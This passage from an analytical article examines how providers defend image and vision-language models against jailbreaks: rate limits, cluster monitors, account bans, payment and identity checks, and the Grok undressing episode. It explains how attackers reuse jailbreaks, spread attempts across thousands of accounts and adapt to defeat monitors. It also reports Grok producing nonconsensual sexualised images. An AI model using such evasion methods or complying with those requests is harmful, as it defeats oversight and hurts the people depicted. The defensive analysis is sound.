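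Attackers are also more likely to succeed once someone has found a jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues reused images that had worked once, the images worked again about 25% of the time on average. The first attacker may have needed thousands of attempts to find such an image, but a person who receives a copy has a better than even chance of success within three attempts. A rate limit can delay the discovery of a jailbreak, but it does very little to stop people from reusing it.

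Requests also differ in difficulty, which changes the calculation. Suppose p varies between requests according to a Beta(1, 999) distribution. The average is still 0.001, but most requests are harder than average and a few are much easier. Averaging the chance of failure, (1 − p)^n, over this distribution gives 999/(999 + n), so

P = 1 − 999/(999 + n)

| Attempts per request | Success if all requests are equally hard | Success if difficulty varies |
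|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 693 | 50% | 41% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 67% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 91% |

The easiest requests succeed early, and the attacker spends later attempts on the hard ones. In this example, halving the allowed attempts from 100 to 50 cuts the success rate from 9.1% to 4.8%, while halving them from 10,000 to 5,000 only cuts it from 91% to 83%. A limit is therefore most useful when it is well below the number of attempts the attack typically needs.

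### Is there really a power law?

Differences in difficulty between requests can also explain the power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data one request at a time in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For each request, the chance that all attempts fail shrank exponentially, as the first formula predicts. The average of this chance over all requests fell more slowly because a small group of very hard requests kept failing. The researchers proved that a power law appears at large numbers of attempts only if there are enough of these hard requests, distributed in a particular way. One text model, Llama 3 8B, answered every request within the attempts allowed, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

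Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent b changes slowly as attempts increase, so there is no exact power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's chance of success is roughly normally distributed. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than a power law implies, so a persistent attacker eventually does better than a fixed power law predicts. The model fits Hughes and colleagues' earlier observation that their forecasts were too low for models with high final success rates.

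Biroli tested five small open text models, with no image inputs. Most of the experiments added noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, which a customer with black-box access cannot do. Biroli also adjusted the noise so that a typical attempt would succeed 1% to 5% of the time. The results are a good reason to distrust long forecasts from a fitted power law, but they don't establish the right curve for attacks on a commercial VLM. In both accounts, an attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed.

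This uncertainty matters when a provider uses a small test to choose a rate limit. If a jailbreak request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. Therefore, 100 failed attempts in a test do not justify a limit that allows thousands.

Neither account covers attackers who learn from each answer. IDEATOR, an attack of this kind by Wang and colleagues, reached its 94% success rate with at most 21 attempts per request. An attacker could make 21 attempts within a day on almost any service in the table of limits, and within a week on a free ChatGPT account.

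### Which attacks can a limit affect?

A rate limit helps against attacks with a low chance of success per attempt, such as trying random variations or adjusting pixels through repeated queries. It has little effect on someone who copies a prompt that already works, or who develops an attack on an open-weight model and uses the provider's service only for the last step.

A rate limit can still reduce harm after a jailbreak has worked, especially for images. Someone with a reliable way to make sexual images of classmates could produce at most 20 a day under the Gemini app's old free limit. The lowest API level for GPT-Image-2 has a limit of 20 a minute, so the same person could make 28,800 a day if the monthly spending cap allowed it. The benefit is smaller for dangerous instructions, because one complete answer may be all the attacker needs.

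### Attackers with many accounts

All of these delays depend on the attacker having few accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says three Chinese AI companies used Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Their campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. That average is close to the 693 attempts in the example above, which one account could make in a week at 100 a day.

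According to Anthropic, the companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. These services spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replace any that the provider bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from other customers. With 20,000 accounts, an attacker could make 693 attempts without using any account more than once, so even a cap of one request per account per day would not delay them.

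Anthropic itself attributed the campaigns to the three companies, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. The campaigns were also meant to collect large volumes of ordinary answers rather than a few forbidden ones. A teenager trying to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo is unlikely to run thousands of accounts. However, an attacker doesn't need to build such a network if a reseller already offers one, and far fewer accounts are enough to shorten the delay. Twenty OpenAI accounts at the lowest paid level would require $100 of credit, all of which the attacker could then spend on attempts.

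A provider can make limits harder to evade with extra accounts by applying them to something scarcer, such as a payment card or a verified person. In one of the campaigns, shared payment methods helped link the accounts. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. But a cap on a shared card or network address can also restrict families, schools and companies that are doing nothing wrong.

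### Who bears the cost of a strict limit?

Heavy users notice limits quickly. Google changed the Gemini app's new allowance about a week after introducing it, following complaints that people reached the limit too soon, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026). McNeal's *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (2026) reports that subscribers complained in December that their quotas had fallen by 40%. Neither change had a stated connection to jailbreaks, but a provider that tightened limits for safety would probably get similar complaints. OpenAI also warns that failed uploads sometimes count towards ChatGPT's upload cap, which is only three a day for free users.

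Developers need much larger allowances because their apps serve many people. In *Introducing gpt-image-2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asked how to get more than 250 images a minute and mentioned having 5,000 requests a minute with Google's competing model. A strict limit might send such a customer to another company, and the provider would lose the business without necessarily preventing any misuse.

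Rate limits may hurt safety testers most because their work looks like an attack. Testing one model with 159 requests and up to 7,200 attempts per request can take 1.1 million attempts, or 31 years at 100 a day. Hughes and colleagues had help from companies whose models they tested. Anthropic supplied computing credits, and OpenAI staff arranged access to its voice system. A researcher without such contacts would struggle to repeat the work under a strict cap. A provider could raise the limits for approved testers, and testers could also forecast from fewer attempts, though with the uncertainty described above.

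A provider can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping normal limits generous and tightening them only after a filter flags several requests from the same account. Suppose an account's limit drops from 100 image requests a day to five after three flags in one day. If the filter caught 67% of image jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless images, as GPT-4.1 Mini did in Azov and colleagues' tests, and its errors were independent, an attacker would trigger the lower limit after four or five attempts on average. A user sending 100 harmless images a day would trigger it about once in 900 days. If the lower limit stayed in place, 693 attempts on one account would take more than four months instead of a week.

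The same rule would not work with an inaccurate filter. One of the filters in those tests wrongly flagged 11% of harmless image inputs, so almost everyone who sent 100 images a day would face the lower limit on the first day. False flags also tend to be concentrated among users such as doctors and content moderators, who would need an exemption or a quick way to appeal.

Lowering a user's rate limit after a filter flags their requests seems better than setting a low limit for everyone, because most of the delay falls on people whose requests look suspicious. The lower limit can also be temporary, which does less damage than a ban when the filter is wrong. But if the provider counts flags separately for each account, an attacker who makes only one or two attempts per account will never get enough flags to trigger the lower limit.

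## Can a provider spot abuse across many requests and accounts?

With stateful monitoring, a provider assesses each request alongside earlier ones from the same conversation, the same account or other customers, so it can catch attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts. This works best against attacks that need many similar attempts.

### Detecting near-identical images

The idea of detecting abuse across many requests is older than today's VLMs. An attacker can make an image classifier (a model that labels pictures) give the wrong label by slightly changing a few pixels. An attacker with black-box access, who sees only the model's outputs, finds these changes by sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for that sequence instead of trying to recognise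 each manipulated picture on its own.

Their detector uses a small neural network, E, to convert each picture into 256 numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers. It then finds the 50 earlier pictures from the same account that are closest to the new one and averages the distances:

d(x) = (1/50) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖

A low average means the account has sent many near-copies. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order.

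They then ran two existing attacks without modifying them. The faster attack needed about 14,700 queries to get one wrong label and triggered 288 detections on average. The slower one needed about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered one detection every 51 queries, which is almost as early as possible for a detector that compares each picture with 50 others. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so even the faster attack would have used up hundreds of accounts.

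Storing these numbers is cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who used Google's image service at its maximum rate for 100 hours would generate 5.5 gigabytes of them, which would cost $0.14 a month to store. Storing the numbers instead of the pictures also reduces the privacy risk.

The detector misses an attack that someone develops on their own computer and sends only once. The false positive rate also depends on honest customers sending unrelated pictures. Customers of a photo-editing app may upload the same portrait a dozen times with small changes, which looks much like an attack.

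Changing the threshold does not solve this problem. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, define the two rates for a detector that flags any pair of pictures at most a distance τ apart:

detection rate = P(distance between a picture and its altered version ≤ τ)

false positive rate = P(distance between two honest pictures ≤ τ)

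Raising τ catches more attack queries but also flags more legitimate ones. The researchers found the same trade-off in every test of two later detectors, using up to a million images.

### Why text is harder to compare

Small changes to a picture leave most of its pixels nearly the same, but an attacker can reword a sentence until it shares hardly any words with the original. A monitor for text therefore has to compare meanings. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that honest users of language models often send similar requests, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. They add that attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, so the monitor has to compare requests from all customers.

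### How a cluster monitor works

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar requests and judges each group as a whole. They designed it for cyberattacks in which the attacker divides the work among many accounts, so that each conversation looks like ordinary software development. Sabolić and colleagues adapted it to jailbreaks. Their version works as follows:

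1. A filter judges the request by itself and may block it.
2. An embedding model converts the request into a vector, so that requests with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the average vector of each existing group, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the best match scores at least 0.6, the request joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new group.
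4. Once a group contains five requests, a second language model reads a sample of them together, starting with any that the filter blocked, and decides whether the group is an attack.
5. If the second model judges the group harmful, the monitor blocks it and rejects every later request that falls into it.

None of these steps uses account information, so opening a new account does not give the attacker a fresh start.

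In Brown and colleagues' original version, the second model reviews a request if it looks suspicious by itself, or if the highest suspicion scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, so several mildly suspicious requests can trigger a review. The second model decides only whether to refuse the current request, which harms honest users less than blocking the whole group.

The monitor must be fast because it has to act before the model answers. It compares each new request only with the group averages, because comparing it with every earlier request would take too long on a large service. The slow second model reads very few requests. For about 99% of simulated traffic, Brown and colleagues' monitor added almost no delay compared with an ordinary filter.

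### How much does it catch?

Brown and colleagues hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With ten honest conversations for every harmful one, their new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of honest conversations. An ordinary monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 honest conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one caught 55%, at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. A popular service probably has a far higher share of honest traffic, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as that share grew.

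Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor under more than 1,100 user names. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. The monitor could therefore help with jailbreaks that people copy from one another, which rate limits hardly affect, because requests containing the same pasted prompt should end up in the same group.

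In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues published the first study of such monitors against iterative jailbreaks, which improve through repeated attempts. The team included researchers from the training programme MATS and the UK AI Security Institute. They used 35 harmful requests and two automated attacks whose only feedback was whether the safeguard blocked each attempt.

| Attack | Maximum attempts per request | Success against a single-request filter | Success with the cluster monitor |
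|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |

The monitor also stopped Best-of-N, the random repetition attack that Hughes and colleagues studied. Attackers who adapted to the monitor regained success rates of up to 100% and could also make it block more honest users.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the safeguard let the harmful request through. They did not check whether a model would then have answered it, so the percentages are not comparable with most attack success rates. The attack runs also contained no honest requests, which on a real service might fall into the same groups and make the second model's decision harder.

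The study supports using a cluster monitor against people who run published attack tools unchanged. It does not justify removing other safeguards, because a skilled attacker can adapt.

### What is unknown for images

Both evaluations used text. A VLM provider would have to compare images and text together, and neither study tested how well that works.

Attacks that adjust pixels through repeated queries should produce the near-copies that the 2019 detector was designed to find, although Sabolić and colleagues note that later attacks defeated image detectors of this type. Attacks that rely on a picture's meaning are harder to group, because two pictures can carry the same request and look nothing alike. A similarity threshold chosen for text may also be useless for pictures and would need new tests, because Yang and colleagues found that image vectors can lie very far from text vectors inside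 a VLM.

Thousands of legitimate users may upload the same news photograph on the same day or ask for the same popular visual style. A provider would have to measure how often the monitor wrongly flags such trends as attacks before using it to block anything.

### How long does a misused account last?

A simpler form of stateful monitoring counts the flags on each account and bans the account when it reaches a limit. Suppose a filter flags a share f of an attacker's attempts, and b flags lead to a ban. An account then lasts b/f attempts on average, and an attacker who needs n attempts will use up about

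accounts = n × f / b

If the filter flags 10% of attempts and the provider bans an account after five flags, an account lasts about 50 attempts. The attacker would then need about 14 accounts to make the 693 attempts in the earlier example. If the filter flagged 67% of attempts, an account would last seven or eight attempts and the attacker would need about 93 accounts.

Banning an account after five flags would inconvenience someone working alone, but would hardly affect a reseller with 20,000 accounts. The ban would also come too late to stop a jailbreak that usually works within four attempts.

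The same rule can eventually ban honest customers if flags never expire. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, an honest account would reach five flags after 2,500 requests on average, or 25 days for someone who sends 100 images a day. If the provider counted only flags from the same day, and the filter's errors were independent, that customer would be wrongly banned less than once in a thousand years. An attacker making 100 attempts a day would still usually lose the account on the first day.

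### Judging a series of pictures

Some misuse, such as a harmful edit made in steps, is visible only when a monitor looks at a whole conversation. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models produce harmful pictures through different routes, including a single edit and a series of edits, while keeping the intended harmful result the same.

| Model | From text alone | Single edit | Series of edits |
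|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 (open) | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

Splitting an edit into steps made the two commercial models only slightly more likely to produce a harmful picture. OmniGen2 produced harmful pictures much less often over several steps than in a single edit, perhaps because it could not follow instructions over that many steps. If so, stepwise edits could become a bigger problem as models get better at long editing sessions.

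An output filter can block the last picture in a series of requests if it is plainly forbidden. But a filter that checks only that picture may not detect that the face belongs to a real person whose photo the user uploaded three steps earlier. The provider needs the uploaded photo, the instructions and the intermediate pictures to judge what the user is doing.

In a picture story, even the final image may be harmless by itself. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the next, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. The antisemitic claim comes from putting the two pictures together.

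The researchers wrote 55 hateful stories of two to five pictures each, in two languages and three visual styles, and ran them on five commercial image models. Each model conveyed the hateful story in more than 80% of the picture series it completed, and GPT Image 2 did so in 99.0%. The researchers then tested how well different safeguards recognised the stories.

| Safeguard | Hateful stories caught |
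|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, an image-safety model | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier | 1.4% |
| Q16, an image-safety classifier | 34.9% |
| A strong general-purpose VLM | 67.5% |
| New method: describe the finished pictures together, then judge them | Up to 80.2% |
| New method: read all prompts so far, plus the user's first image | 92.6% |
| New method: read all prompts so far, when the user supplies no image | 97.3% |

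The monitor that reads the prompts can end the conversation before the model draws the last picture. It also caught more than the methods that examined the finished pictures, probably because the user's instructions make the story more explicit.

For conversations without an uploaded image, the false positive rate was 1.82%. The harmless stories in this test were minimally edited copies of the hateful ones, so the monitor might make fewer mistakes on ordinary comics and picture books. But the hateful prompts weren't written to fool this monitor, so the 97.3% applies to people who don't know how it works or don't try to get around it.

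### What providers publish about bans and misuse

Brown and colleagues cite published reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on misuse the companies found, and describe one case in detail. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against 30 targets around the world, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic uncovered it by combining evidence from separate sessions. This case shows that monitoring across sessions can work, but it doesn't show what share of similar operations a provider misses.

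Anthropic also reports how many accounts it bans. The total was 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The latest total is almost eight times the 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, an Anthropic figure cited by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI accounts.

Anthropic may have counted more kinds of ban in the later total, so this increase does not mean that jailbreaks became eight times as common. According to the 2026 page, enforcement covers breaches of the company's terms of service and its rules on supported countries, as well as its usage policy. The page for 2024 mentions only the usage policy. Even the 24,000 or so fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns would make up only 0.2% of the 11.4 million. Outsiders would need a breakdown by reason for the ban to learn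 anything about jailbreaks from these figures.

When a provider detects child sexual abuse material, it can report it outside the company. Anthropic uses hash-matching, which checks a short digital fingerprint of each file uploaded to its own services against a list of known abuse images. It reports matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. Hash-matching cannot identify new images, including those a model has just generated. Anthropic has since added classifiers, which may recognise some of them. The company regularly publishes figures on reports to NCMEC, bans, appeals and government requests for data.

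Providers can find abuse through user reports as well as automated monitoring. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using both. A user report may be the only way a provider learns about a harmful picture that its filters let through.

### Logs, privacy and zero-retention contracts

Stateful monitoring requires records of past activity, and the provider has to decide how long to keep them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the retention periods in providers' own documents as of May 2026.

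| Service | How long the provider keeps logs for abuse monitoring |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | 30 days |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No retention |
| Google Vertex AI, standard terms | 90 days |
| Google Vertex AI, certain models with extra safety terms | 60 days |

Log retention periods limit which attacks an investigator can reconstruct. An attacker making 100 attempts a day would finish 693 attempts within a week, so a 30-day log would contain all of them. At three attempts a day, a 30-day log would contain only the latest 90, and a 90-day log would contain the latest 270.

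Customers such as hospitals and law firms may insist on zero retention because their requests contain confidential material. The provider can still filter each request as it arrives, but it cannot compare the request with earlier ones or search old conversations after discovering a new jailbreak. OpenAI also offers an intermediate option, subject to its approval, that keeps customer content out of the monitoring logs.

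A provider could keep only the vectors, much as the 2019 detector kept numbers instead of pictures. Whether a zero-retention contract allows this would depend on its wording. Keeping only vectors would also disable part of the cluster monitor, because the second model has to read the requests. The provider could instead keep the text of flagged requests only, but it would lose the requests that look harmless individually and reveal an attack when read together.

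### Wrongful bans and blocked groups

In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans (about 4%). A year later, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (about 3%). These low rates could mean that most bans were correct or that the company rejects valid appeals. No AI Lockout argues that ordinary users have only "a form and silence".

The number of wrongful bans is also uncertain because most banned users never appeal. In the second half of 2025, there was about one appeal for every 28 bans. Anthropic granted 3.3% of appeals. If the same share of all bans were wrong, about 47,000 accounts would have been banned by mistake. The true number could be lower, since people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, or higher if Anthropic turned down valid appeals. A provider could get a better estimate by having human reviewers check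 a random sample of bans.

Anthropic says its responses to violations of its child-safety rules include warnings, changes to the user's prompt and account restrictions. It may ban users for severe or repeated abuse.

Blocking a whole group can also wrongly cut customers off from a subject because of other people's behaviour. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests, the cluster monitor blocked 3.5% of honest requests, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone. At those rates, someone who sends 30 honest requests a day would be wrongly refused about once a day instead of once every ten days. As with other false positives, most of these refusals would probably affect people whose work involves a blocked subject, such as security researchers.

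These errors would be much more serious if each refusal counted towards a ban. At a rate of 3.5%, an honest customer would collect five flags after about 143 requests, or within five days at 30 requests a day. A provider should therefore not count group blocks towards a ban until a reviewer has looked at the customer's own requests. It could also let group blocks expire, or judge each new request separately, as Brown and colleagues do.

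## Does charging users or checking who they are reduce misuse?

Charging for a feature probably reduces misuse, mainly because far fewer people can use it. There is little evidence that charging changes how paying users behave. Identity checks could reduce misuse more, because they make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but there is little public evidence that they do. Neither measure helps much when the attacker is using somebody else's account.

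### Fewer users or better behaviour?

An access rule can shrink the group of people who have a feature. It can also deter people who still have it, if they expect the provider or the police to find them. The amount of misuse is roughly

misuse = U × m × r × s

where U is the number of users, m is the share who try to misuse the feature, r is the number of attempts each of them makes and s is the share of attempts that succeed. A fee lowers U, and deterrence lowers m. Rate limits act on r, and filters act on s.

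Suppose a million people use a free photo editor and 2% of them, or 20,000, try to undress someone in a photo. The provider starts charging, and 5% of all users pay. If misusers are as likely to pay as everyone else, 1,000 of them remain. The number of misusers falls by 95%, but they still make up 2% of users. If the payment record also deters half of those 1,000, their share falls to about 1%.

However, misusers may be more willing to pay than other users. If half of the 20,000 misusers pay, 10,000 remain among about 59,000 users. Misuse halves, but misusers' share of users rises from 2% to 17%. A provider therefore needs to measure both total misuse and this share to judge the fee's effect.

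Access rules come in several forms:

| Rule | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Keeps out people who can't or won't pay, and leaves a billing record | The payment details may be false or belong to someone else |
| Identity documents | Tie an account to a checked person, so a ban is harder to escape | The provider or a contractor has to handle sensitive documents |
| Vetted access | Reserves a risky function for approved people or organisations | Approval is slow and favours large institutions |
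| Regional block | Switches a function off in certain countries | People elsewhere can still use it |
| Removing a feature | Takes the function away from everyone | Legitimate users lose it too |

Payment reveals less about a customer than an identity check does. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government-issued document before they could use certain models, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under such a rule, someone who wanted to verify 20,000 organisations within 90 days would need 20,000 documents.

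Regional blocks depend on where the user is, so a British block does not protect a woman in London if the person editing her photo is in a country where the function still works. Some users can also get around a block by disguising their location or going through a reseller. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but the Chinese companies it accused of distillation reached the model through resellers.

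### What happened with Grok

The closest thing to a public test of a payment rule took place on the social network X in January 2026. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, owned X at the time. Users can reply to a photo on X and ask Grok's public account to edit it, and Grok posts the edited picture in the same thread.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why this made abuse so easy. Someone who wanted a fake intimate picture used to need a suitable tool and a photo of the victim, and then had to publish the result elsewhere. On X, a single public request replaced all of these steps.

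The main events took just over two weeks:

- On 29 December 2025, X made it easy to edit photos with Grok.
- On 31 December, xAI's head, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the feature soared.
- On 8 or 9 January 2026, depending on the account, X limited image creation through Grok to paying subscribers.
- On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

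Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The number fell significantly after the payment rule, but the newspaper doesn't give a figure.

The 14 January measures also included a regional block. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X stopped users from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where such images are illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok altogether.

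### How many of the pictures were abusive?

The European non-profit AI Forensics examined about 20,000 images from the last week of December and 1 January for its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Its later report, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), puts the share of images showing people in minimal attire below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

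Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women in a set of 525,000, and another to classify whether those images were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. It classified 65% of the sample as sexualised, so it estimated that about 3 million of the full set were. It counted images of men and children as well as women, and its definition of sexualised included anyone in underwear or swimwear.

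CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and from this estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics reported that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes harmless images.

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology collected 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. A VLM flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate picture of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations with retrievable pictures. Excluding 57 cases in which users wrote as if they were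 the person in the photo, the figure is 2.94%.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
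| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

The table's two figures use different definitions, so they don't show that misuse fell from 65% to 3%. CCDH could have counted a picture of an invented person in a swimsuit, but the Delft researchers required both a real person and an explicit request. Nobody applied the Delft definition to the images from early January.

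The 3% figure seems fairly solid. Some of the 1,436 conversations with missing pictures may have involved abuse that users or X had since deleted, but even if all of them did, the share would be only 5.8%. How the conversations were classified is a larger source of uncertainty, because a single person reviewed the flagged ones, and reviewers in an earlier check sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate.

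If Grok had gone back to posting about 35,000 images a day, as it did in late December before the surge, a 3% share would still mean around 1,000 abusive images every day. The estimates for early January imply about 200,000 a day using the newspaper's count and 270,000 using CCDH's, so 1,000 a day would be a huge improvement but still a serious problem.

### Did the payment rule cause the fall?

The two AI Forensics figures are the most useful for judging the payment rule because they use the same description of the images. The share of images fitting that description fell from 53% to under 10%, mostly or entirely before X announced its block on 14 January. Charging may therefore have reduced misuse.

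But a fee that simply removed most users would have left the share about the same. For the fee alone to explain the fall, it must have discouraged requests for revealing pictures far more than other requests. If r₁ is the fraction of revealing pictures that remained and r₂ is the fraction of other pictures that remained, then

r₁/r₂ = (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.1

If, for example, the number of other pictures had halved, the number of revealing pictures would have had to fall by 95%. A fee might have this effect if most of the abuse came from people who had joined a craze and would never pay to continue. A new filter is a simpler explanation. X may well have started changing its safeguards before the announcement, and AI Forensics interprets the fall as a sign that X had added some safeguards.

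The craze may also have been fading. Governments were threatening action, and victims were objecting publicly. Separating these causes would require a group of similar users who did not face the payment rule, and X offered none.

Comparing X with Grok's separate app and website cannot isolate the effect of the fee, because people who seek out a private tool with an adult mode differ from people who join a public trend. Conger and colleagues report that the restrictions on X did not extend to the app and website, and AI Forensics found that people could use them to make far more explicit images, including full nudity. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that the group examined 2,000 conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity. This suggests that demand had not disappeared.

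The block on revealing edits was also incomplete. In the days after 14 January, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced some other revealing outfits. In the Delft data, only 5.2% of the abusive conversations included requests to put someone in swimwear, while 60.4% included requests to make clothes more revealing. Users could also reach a sexualised picture through many small edits. A rule about particular garments was therefore too narrow. Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation and all its images.

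The case is also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because much of the misuse didn't require one. Kapoor notes that very simple requests had been enough to undress people in images. A monthly fee is probably less likely to deter someone prepared to spend hours getting around a safeguard than someone copying a joke.

### Does a payment record deter people who pay?

X presented the payment rule as a way to prevent anonymous abuse. It has paying subscribers' card details on file, so in theory it can identify anyone who makes an illegal picture. Musk had said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

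*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, who pointed out that people can give false information and use temporary payment methods. He also objected that the change only helps after someone has made the picture. The article also quotes a spokesperson for the British prime minister, who said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

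Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had repeatedly sexualised, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. If so, their owners had paid and had details on file, yet still made the pictures in public. This is only one victim's account, but it is direct evidence against the idea that a billing record is enough to deter misuse. She also argued that the rule leaves victims to report each case and the police to track down each offender.

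A billing record affects only one part of the risk an offender faces:

chance of consequences = chance of detection × chance of identification × chance that someone acts

Suppose X detected one abusive request in ten, and X or the police acted on one identified case in ten. If payment made identification certain, 1% of abusive requests would still lead to consequences for the offender. X would deter more abuse by detecting and acting on more of it than by collecting more names.

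The Delft study suggests that action against repeat offenders might be most effective. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of all cases. If X had banned every user after their first case in the sample, and none had returned, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. The true figure is probably higher, since the study captured only some of each user's requests.

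Identity checks make bans last. This is a better argument for them than the one X gave, because it holds even if offenders don't worry about being caught. A fee also helps a little, because a banned user has to pay again, but St. Clair was paying only $8 a month. That is unlikely to stop someone determined to make such pictures, since people who use specialised "nudifier" sites already pay.

A payment rule could still stop some important groups. Teenagers without a bank card may find it hard to subscribe, and they are among the people most likely to target classmates. The published data do not show how many of them X's rule kept out.

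### Where the UK and EU investigations stand

The payment rule did not satisfy the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January, three days after the rule was announced. It called the block of 14 January "a welcome development" but kept the case open. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

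The investigation was still open in December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom has set aside questions about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks, and it has not issued a provisional decision. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

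British law covered X more fully than it covered Grok itself. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act generally covers images that users share with one another, and a private exchange with a chatbot falls outside that part of the law. The UK's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation into both X and xAI. Since 6 February, it has also been a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on further offences of making or supplying the tools.

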